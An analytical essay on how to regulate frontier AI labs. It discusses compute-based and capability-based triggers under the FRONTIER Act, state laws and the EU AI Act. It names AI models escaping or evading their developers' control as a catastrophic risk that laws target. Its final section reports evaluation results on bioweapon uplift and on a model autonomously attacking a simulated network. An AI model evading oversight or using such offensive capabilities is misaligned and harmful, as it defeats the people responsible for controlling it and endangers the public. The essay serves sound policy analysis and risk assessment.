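# What to Regulate in a Frontier Lab's AI, as Distinct from Its Business Practices

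## The parts of a frontier lab's AI and where a rule can attach

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains one, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Legislators took an interest in these companies once it became plausible that a model good at chemistry or programming could also help someone make a weapon or break into a power company's network. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, California passed a law only for frontier developers in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), came in July 2026.

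A law on frontier AI can regulate the lab as a company, or it can regulate the technology the lab makes, which engineers can measure, copy, restrict or switch off. A technology-based rule applies based on a property of a model, or on how someone runs, shares or releases it. An entity-based rule applies based on a property of the company, such as its spending or governance. A third family, use-based rules, governs what people do with AI, in hiring or lending for example, whichever model they use. Use-based rules will still be needed however good the frontier laws become. Toner and Fist, writing up a series of expert workshops in 2023, pointed out that algorithmic discrimination, disinformation and job displacement do not mainly come from the most advanced systems.

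### One model from the first training run to the latest update

A model begins as a very large set of numbers with no useful values. In the first and largest training run, thousands of specialised chips adjust those numbers, often for months, until the model predicts text well. The finished numbers are the model weights, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. At this step, a regulator could mostly record counts, usually of training compute, the total number of operations used to train the model. Compute is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Toner and Fist described a registry in which developers would report compute, the number of parameters, and key facts about the training data.

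A lab's spending is a fact about its business, and it is only loosely related to how much compute the lab uses. The FRONTIER Act counts whatever a company pays for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI as development spending, so a company could spend a lot on many modest models and never train a big one. Neither spending nor compute shows what a model will be able to do. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, which *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls the unexpected capabilities problem. A rule that applies before a model is finished has to use a proxy, because there is no finished model to test.

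The next part is post-training, the later rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, refuses some requests and can use tools. A regulator could look at the extra compute, the behaviour the training rewards, and test scores before and after. Labs also need to hire people to write and grade the examples, which is a business practice. Labour law covers how a lab pays its graders, but what it tells them to reward shapes how the model behaves.

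Labs test a model during training and again before release. A capability evaluation tests what the model can do, here mostly dangerous abilities, and its result is clearly a technical fact. Whether that result affects a launch depends on the lab's governance. Someone needs the authority to hold back a launch after a bad score, and it matters whether that person answers to the executive who set the launch date. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers both the thresholds at which it treats a capability as dangerous and the internal governance that makes its staff follow the framework.

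A lab's engineers may be running a model to write code or do research before any customer sees it. Outsiders cannot observe this internal use directly. The technical facts about it are which systems the model can reach, how many copies run at once, and what the logs record. How the lab treats its staff is a business practice, but it matters here because employees may be the only witnesses. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months by default.

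Developers then release most frontier models as hosted models, keeping the weights while users connect over the internet. At this stage, a regulator could observe or restrict who has access, what the filters block, and what the surrounding software (the scaffold) lets the model do, such as browse the web or run programs. Revenue and marketing also start here, but consumer law covered false advertising long before language models existed. According to Anderljung and colleagues, the difficulty at this stage is that nobody knows how to reliably prevent people from misusing a widely released model.

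Some developers publish the weights instead, or publish them later. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and retrain it. Once the file is public, a regulator cannot recall the copies. The company's reason for publishing, perhaps to win over programmers or undercut a rival, is a business fact that does not affect what a downloader can do. A thief who posts the weights online creates the same technical situation without any decision by the company. The FRONTIER Act treats unauthorised access to the weights as a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report within 72 hours.

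Labs continue to change models after release by retraining them, adding features and opening new ways to customise them. The version label is a business fact that may not reflect how much has changed technically, since a marketing department may call a large change a minor version or a small one a new generation. The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, such as releasing weights or adding a feature. The definition is partly circular, because whether a change requires a new assessment depends partly on whether one is necessary. The bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write proper criteria.

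Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules have to cover development, deployment and the period after deployment, because a safeguard at one stage can fail at the next. That seems right, but it leaves open which facts a rule should use at each stage. Breaking a law into its parts helps answer that question.

### Trigger, duty and order

A drafter can choose three parts of a law separately. The trigger is the fact that brings a model or a company under the law. The duty is what the law then requires. The order is what a regulator may command in a particular case, such as handing over documents or switching off a model. Each can attach to the technology or to the company, and the three don't have to match.

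A one-sentence statute could say that a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations may not punish an employee who reports a danger to the government. The trigger is a technical fact that an engineer could check from the training records, but the duty concerns how the company treats its employees. An inspector would read emails and personnel files, and would need to know no more about neural networks than about any other product. If the company did fire the employee, the natural remedy would be to order it, as an employer, to give the job back. A different law could use revenue as the trigger, require the company to test every model for help with weapons, and order it to withdraw any model that fails.

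Actual drafting has come close to the first version. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws. Section 113 of the draft barred developers of frontier models from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July FRONTIER Act from Trahan's office lists no whistleblower section.

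Whistleblower protection also complicates the division between technology and company. Anderljung and colleagues listed it, with disclosure and monitoring, among the ways to let regulators see how labs develop models. A rule can therefore attach to the lab as an employer even though its purpose is to reveal facts about the model.

The FRONTIER Act combines technology-based and entity-based rules. Its first trigger is training compute, and revenue and spending then place some developers in tiers with heavier duties. Those duties include assessing each model for dangerous capabilities and securing its weights, both of which are technology-based. The same section also imposes an entity-based duty, requiring a privately held large developer to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The emergency order is technology-based, since the Secretary of Commerce could use it to suspend or restrict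 the development, deployment or internal use of a particular model.

Separating a rule's trigger from its duty clears up a fair amount of argument. If compute is a poor measure of danger, that is an objection to the trigger and not to the duty. If publishing a safety framework is mere paperwork, the problem is the duty, and a better trigger would not fix it. A duty has to address the harm, while a trigger only has to sort companies or models into covered and not covered. A trigger can therefore be crude, but it should be easy to measure and hard to fake.

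Duties also differ in how specific they are. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, contrasted a principle, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, with a rule that prescribes a particular testing protocol. A rule is clearer to companies and easier to enforce, but it adapts less well to change and encourages box-ticking. They recommended starting mostly with principles under close oversight and moving towards rules as regulators learn. Their case rests on contestable assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, which falls between the two approaches, each developer would write its own framework, subject to minimum requirements that the Under Secretary would set and review every year.

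### What, who, where and when

Lawyers ask four questions about what any statute covers, and the answers for a frontier law are less obvious than they look.

The FRONTIER Act covers general-purpose models that are trained on broad data and exceed its compute threshold. A specialised system for designing proteins would probably not be covered, even if it were dangerous.

Because a model cannot owe a duty, the bill must also specify which person or company does. It puts the duty on the entity that trained the model or began to train it. A bank that only uses the model for customer service is not a frontier developer, so regulating the bank still requires use-based rules.

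Where a law applies depends on the legislature's powers. The FRONTIER Act rests on Congress's authority over interstate and foreign commerce, so its definitions repeat that phrase. The EU AI Act applies to a developer in California that puts a model on the European market.

The bill ties its rules both to calendar dates and to stages in a model's life. A large developer would have to publish its framework by a year after enactment or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts the training run, but its public report on a model is due only when it deploys the model. The bill defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation. Internal use therefore doesn't count as deployment, so the drafters had to name it separately wherever they wanted to cover it.

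### The harm these laws aim at

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk in two steps. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, including merely storing or using it, will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

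- gives help that is not publicly available towards developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or in the same way does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or its user.

Three exclusions narrow this. Information does not count if people can find it in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model, so a lab could not excuse its own model by showing that a rival's model provides the same information. Lawful federal government activity does not count, and neither does harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. "Property" excludes falls in share value.

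The phrase "single incident" and the list probably determine the law's reach more than the numbers do. A hundred deaths in a hundred separate incidents over a year would not qualify. Every item on the list is something a model does, so a lab could cause billions in losses by ruining its investors or misleading its customers without meeting the definition. The list also omits highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation, which Anderljung and colleagues had included in its academic predecessor.

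The bill also doesn't set a ceiling on risk. Mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This test allows a very useful model to carry more risk than a less useful one, and someone has to quantify, or at least judge, the benefits of a system that may not yet be on the market.

### The laws and the bill that recur

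*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to get evidence. Companies design and disclose their own risk management, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The California law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027 ("New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028 ("Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

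The federal bill would displace much of this. Its sponsors want one national standard instead of what the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte called a patchwork of state regulations, and the summary from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the bill's override clause. The bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new wording on containing models, after the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*,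 2026).

| Instrument | What it does | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | Law since 2024; duties on these models began in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Requires published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
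| New York RAISE Act | Requires published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027; registration open |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's law, with annual independent audits | Signed July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Would require frameworks, audits and incident reports, allow emergency orders and override state laws on the same points | Not law; lapses on 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, unless enacted first |

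## Training compute as the trigger

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as a foundation model (one that a developer trains on broad data for many uses) that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵, and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses systemic risk. The American threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. No model on the market had crossed it when the order was signed. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for these definitions, and that seems right. The case for counting operations is much stronger than the case for any particular threshold. Drafters wanted to cover the next generation of models and had to set the line somewhere.

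### Why lawmakers count operations

The main reason to use training compute as the trigger is that it can be estimated early. A developer has to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on before it books the chips, and those two figures determine the number of operations closely enough for a notice to a regulator. Heim and Koessler (2024) emphasize this timing in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A measure used to select models for a first look has to be cheap and available early, which in their view rules out capability tests and user numbers.

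A regulator can also infer something about a model from its training compute. Researchers have found scaling laws, under which loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, falls smoothly as developers increase compute, data and parameters together. Abilities improve less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The early models scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking. They may be right, but a regulator worried about cyberattacks also has to judge success that way, because an exploit either works or it doesn't.

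Outsiders can roughly check how much compute a developer used for training. By Heim and Koessler's figures, an Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. A cloud company that rented out the chips can therefore calculate the maximum number of operations without seeing any code or data. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also exempts universities and small firms.

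Heim and Koessler regard training compute as fairly robust to circumvention, because a developer that cuts its compute to stay under the threshold will normally end up with a weaker, less dangerous model. This argument holds as long as compute remains the main way to make a model better.

### Working out the count

For an ordinary language model, a rule of thumb gives the number of operations in the main training run:

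operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in the model, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to predict the token, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

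Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half of the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the American threshold with a model of the same size.

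DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of 2024, needs more care. It is a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on any one token. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The computer only performs operations for the active part:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

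This is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. An official who used all 671 billion parameters in the formula would get 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly presume systemic risk.

### How many models will cross the lines

The compute thresholds are fixed while training runs grow, so the number of models above them rises. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how fast that number will rise. It also examines a relative threshold, which covers any model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far.

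| Line | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | about 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | not given | 14 to 16 new models a year, 2025 to 2028 | 6 to 35 |

Kumar and Manning started from the world's total AI compute and assumed that it would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one, a weighting they call subjective. They assigned 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 percent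 of all training compute. Finally, a simulation drew models of each size until it had used up the compute.

The data come from the research organisation Epoch AI's list of notable models. The list includes models that are widely cited, expensive, popular, historically important or the best at something, so it leaves out many ordinary models and the medians are probably too low. The data on model sizes also end in 2023, before developers began to sell models that reason at length. The forecast covers only released models, so it doesn't count those a lab keeps for itself.

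The count of 81 models also doesn't predict a regulator's caseload. Some of the models will be available only in China, and image generators may not count as general-purpose, but a company that modifies someone else's model may come under the rules too. Ownership matters more, because one lab can release a dozen models and California applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. The 81 models might therefore involve quite a small number of heavily regulated companies. Maldonado cites a later Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, and objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will cover a couple of hundred.

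A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would keep the number of covered models steady, but it would also release models from the law whenever someone trained a larger one. Suppose the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵. If a competitor then trains a model with 5 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 5 × 10²⁶, and the law no longer covers models between the old and new thresholds, although their capabilities haven't changed. A developer would also need to know the size of its rivals' largest runs to be sure whether the law covered its own models.

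It is not obvious whether a compute threshold should be raised or lowered. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. There is reason to raise it if models just above it turn out to be harmless, or if society gets better at fending off attacks.

### What belongs in the count

The formula covers one training run, but a lab does much other computing on the way to a finished model, and someone has to decide which of it counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, collected cases where this is hard to decide as part of an argument for regulating large developers instead of models.

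Synthetic data is training text that a model has written. Writing a token takes only about two operations per parameter, because the parameters aren't being adjusted. A model with 405 billion parameters would use about 8 × 10²³ operations to write a trillion tokens, or 2 percent of what Meta used to train Llama. The share grows if a lab generates many attempts at each problem and discards most of them. Researchers usually count only the final pretraining run, but a recital to the EU AI Act also counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* observes that there is no agreed standard for what to count.

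Whether compute used in failed runs should count depends on whether the total is a proxy for the model's ability or for the company's resources. Training often breaks down partway, and engineers restart it from a saved copy, losing the work done since that copy was made. The lost work left no trace in the finished weights, so it should not count toward a measure of ability, but it should count toward a measure of resources. A technique that a lab tried on the model without success is harder to classify, because it changed the weights without improving them.

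The largest item in dispute is reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Heim and Koessler would leave all post-training out of the compute count. When they wrote in 2024, post-training usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining and rarely more than 14 percent. The scaling laws described only pretraining, and because downstream developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, counting post-training would mean measuring compute again each time.

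A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that post-training took 10 to 20 percent of the total training budget. A LessWrong comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* put reinforcement learning for xAI's Grok 4 at almost the scale of pretraining. That is an outsider's estimate, but there is little doubt that post-training's share has grown. A model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pretraining stays under the American threshold if post-training adds 1 percent. If post-training makes up 20 percent of the total, the model exceeds the threshold at 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. If post-training uses as much compute as pretraining, the total is 1.8 × 10²⁶.

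Adding pretraining and reinforcement learning compute together treats every operation as equal. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the newer reinforcement learning methods to need much less compute than pretraining for the gains they bring, so an operation in reinforcement learning may improve a model far more than one in pretraining.

Learning after release would make the compute count useless. Current laws are written as if training ends at some point. If a model kept updating its weights while it served customers, a literal reading of "training compute" would include all the compute the model ever used. Running a popular model for all its users can take several orders of magnitude more compute than training it did, so nearly any successful product would cross the threshold.

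Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a lab that uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a successor with that design below the compute threshold. They ask whether the successor should count as covered because of where the idea came from, and whether it matters if human researchers did half of the work. No method of counting operations settles this, because the successor inherited an idea from the covered model.

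Heim and Koessler think the exact method of counting compute is not critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so a 20 percent disagreement amounts to about seven weeks of growth. This argument works well for models that will far exceed the threshold, but less well for a developer that intends to stop just below it, as Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some to do. They also expect regulators to respond by auditing training practices, which would burden both sides without improving safety. Two states with identically worded laws could even reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

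### Better models without more training compute

Critics have doubted from the start that training compute, even when counted consistently, tracks what a model can do. Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere For AI, made this case in a 2024 essay, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) restates it for policymakers. Cleaner data, new architectures and better fine-tuning all improve a model without a matching increase in compute. Risk also depends on things the count leaves out, such as what is in the training data and where people use the model. Biden's order partly reflected this by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models that use biological sequence data.

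Cohere, which sells language models itself, cites small models that beat much larger ones, such as an 8-billion-parameter model that outperforms one with 176 billion. This part of its evidence is weaker than it looks, because the smaller model may have used more training compute, which depends on the number of training tokens as well as parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 7 × 10²³ operations to train, about twice as many as a model with 176 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens.

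OpenAI's o1 was a harder case for defenders of the threshold. OpenAI released it in September 2024, when many people expected a much larger model. The company had used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem before answering, and it did much better than earlier models in mathematics and programming. The smaller o1-mini also outperformed many frontier models in those subjects. People dispute whether o1 would have crossed 10²⁶, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly would not have. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding.

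These models also perform better when they have longer to think. Longer thinking takes more inference compute, which a customer or a lab buys for each question, so the same weights can be mediocre with a little compute and excellent with a lot. Training compute is fixed when training ends, so regulators could count it more accurately and still not know how well the model performs when someone uses a thousand times more inference compute on an answer.

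Caputo (2025) concluded in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the laws then in force or in draft relied on an assumption about pretraining that was ceasing to hold. Data published in late 2026 support this conclusion for one period and contradict it for the next.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed how little the loss changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Except in GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must have come from post-training and reasoning. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, as Lorica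 (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that capabilities sped up around the time developers scaled up inference compute, made heavier use of reinforcement learning and began training models that write out their reasoning. These changes arrived within a few months of each other, so it is hard to say which caused the acceleration. One of the four measures showed no acceleration. On that measure, models had five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on.

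Pretraining gains then sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the independent evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

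The graph plots loss against release dates, not operations, so it does not prove that algorithmic progress has outpaced compute. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and caught up on compute. If so, a count of operations would have reflected the added compute but not the research. The published figures do not show how much each contributed.

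OpenAI admits that the held-out sample used for the measurement is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could make the early years look flatter than they were but would not explain a drop in 2026. Broad capability indexes show no break matching the one in the loss data. METR's hypothesis for this mismatch is that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

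Better algorithms weaken the link between training compute and ability more slowly and predictably. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* relies on estimates, made before the current generation of models, that algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations would take one-sixteenth as many three years later, or about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold.

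Small developers probably do not get all of that benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help large runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A rate of progress measured at the frontier would then overstate how quickly dangerous abilities become available to everyone else. However, Maldonado lists several ways to derive a small model from a powerful one without a large training run and at a fraction of the cost, including distillation, which means training on the stronger model's outputs. New York's law covered distilled models until amendments in March 2026 removed that provision.

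### Counting loss instead of operations

If compute matters because it lowers loss, a law might use loss directly. Pachocki proposed something close to this, with voluntary limits that labs would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. A limit based on loss would account for algorithmic progress, because a more efficient method lowers loss for a given amount of compute. Anthropic responded in December by publishing its own curve.

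Using loss as the trigger would not solve the problem that o1 exposed. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. A limit on loss would give labs a reason to get more capability from reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

Perplexity is easier to fake than a count of training operations. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might struggle with subtler ones, and sometimes it would be unclear whether a new training method was a trick at all. Larsen and colleagues still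 support the proposal as one part of a larger scheme.

A more basic drawback of loss as a legal trigger is that labs use different data and different ways of splitting text, so their scores are not comparable unless a third party runs a common test. A cloud company can estimate operations from its rental records, but it cannot work out loss from them. Loss seems a poor way to decide which labs a law covers, though it may turn out to be useful for covered labs to report.

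### Compute as a filter

Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of these criticisms. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. They would use it mainly to select models for a closer look. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results would determine what safeguards it needs. A law might require some precautions based on compute alone, but the developer should be able to drop them if they prove unnecessary. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes the same view.

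A good reply to the complaint that the compute threshold covers harmless models is that their developers only have to file a notice and run a round of tests. This assumes that a harmless model can then be exempted, and the laws differ on that. The EU lets a developer rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The American state laws define a frontier model by its training compute, so a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model however badly it does on every test. Their revenue tier spares small companies the heaviest duties, regardless of what their models can do. The reply also gets weaker as the duties get heavier, since an annual independent audit like the one in the Illinois law demands more of a developer than a notice and a round of tests.

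The filter argument is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody is required to examine them more closely. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. On the upper figure, a model pretrained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations might perform like one pretrained with 10²⁶ and no such improvements, yet it would fall below both thresholds. They answer that other laws will cover some of these models and that regulators can add further measures, such as capability tests, when compute becomes a worse guide. The EU already has a similar measure, since the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, but this helps only once somebody has noticed the model.

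The seriousness of the gap depends a lot on who trained the model. The o1-mini case is less alarming because the model came from OpenAI, which regulators were unlikely to overlook. If a law used the compute count to identify developers and then applied its duties to all their advanced models, one large training run would bring a developer's small models under the law too. Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and replace the count with a company's annual spending on AI research or compute. Either approach would cover a large lab that found a way to reach the same abilities with less training compute.

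Neither would cover a small company that improves an open-weight model with reinforcement learning or distils a stronger one, because it has no large training run to count and no large budget to report. The filter argument does not answer this criticism, which will matter more as those methods get cheaper. Even so, Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had devised a property of models that worked better as a proxy. Compute still identifies the companies at the frontier fairly well, as long as they keep doing enormous training runs, but it is much less reliable for deciding which models are dangerous.

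## Dangerous capabilities as the trigger and the standard

Legislators count training compute because they cannot tell in advance whether a model will be able to do serious harm. A law could instead refer directly to that ability by setting a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a rule begins to apply. The threshold could be the trigger that brings a developer under the law, or a standard that determines what a developer already under the law has to do. For example, a developer might have to add safeguards before release once a model can help an amateur make a weapon.

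Labs adopted capability thresholds before legislatures did. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched capability levels with safeguards, and the company promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Company policies like this one became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A company can change a threshold it has set for itself, and Anthropic substantially revised its policy in February 2026.

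Bullock and colleagues (2024) point out in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that a definition based on capability stays accurate when developers learn to train equally able models with less compute. Such a definition is also much harder to apply than a compute threshold. A company can count the operations used to train a model, but it takes judgment to decide whether the model shows "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks, as President Biden's executive order put it, or has "high impact capabilities", the EU AI Act's phrase.

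### Four abilities and their thresholds

Most proposals name the same four abilities: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, escaping human control, and automating AI research. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to governments, would require tests for all four, though it mentions only biological weapons under the first. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers the first three but does not list automated AI research.

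For weapons, an evaluation tries to measure uplift, meaning how much further people get with the model than without it. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, compares the model's scores on automated tests with levels that the company considers notable:

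| Test | Notable level | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade screening by DNA suppliers | All five criteria for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | All five criteria for 1 pathogen |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | 75th percentile of 57 human participants | Above it on both |
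| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | Score of a specialised protein model | Above it |

There is no formula for turning these scores into a decision. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities. To assess CB-2 capabilities, it also relied on specialists who worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic decided the model fell short of CB-2 because it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

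That judgment may well be right, but it rests on the views of a few people who disagreed widely. In June, Anthropic had already said that the same judgment was much less clear for the previous model, Mythos 5, than for earlier models. A court would struggle to review such a decision or to tell whether a rival lab had applied the same standard.

Cyber evaluations produce clearer results, because a program can check whether a break-in worked. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which required breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025. AISI also had the model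 attack a simulated company network. Capturing the network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

AISI did not set a pass mark. A drafter might choose the complete takeover of a network without human help, but would also have to specify how often the model must succeed. With a success rate of 3 in 10, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the owner. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended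 ones.

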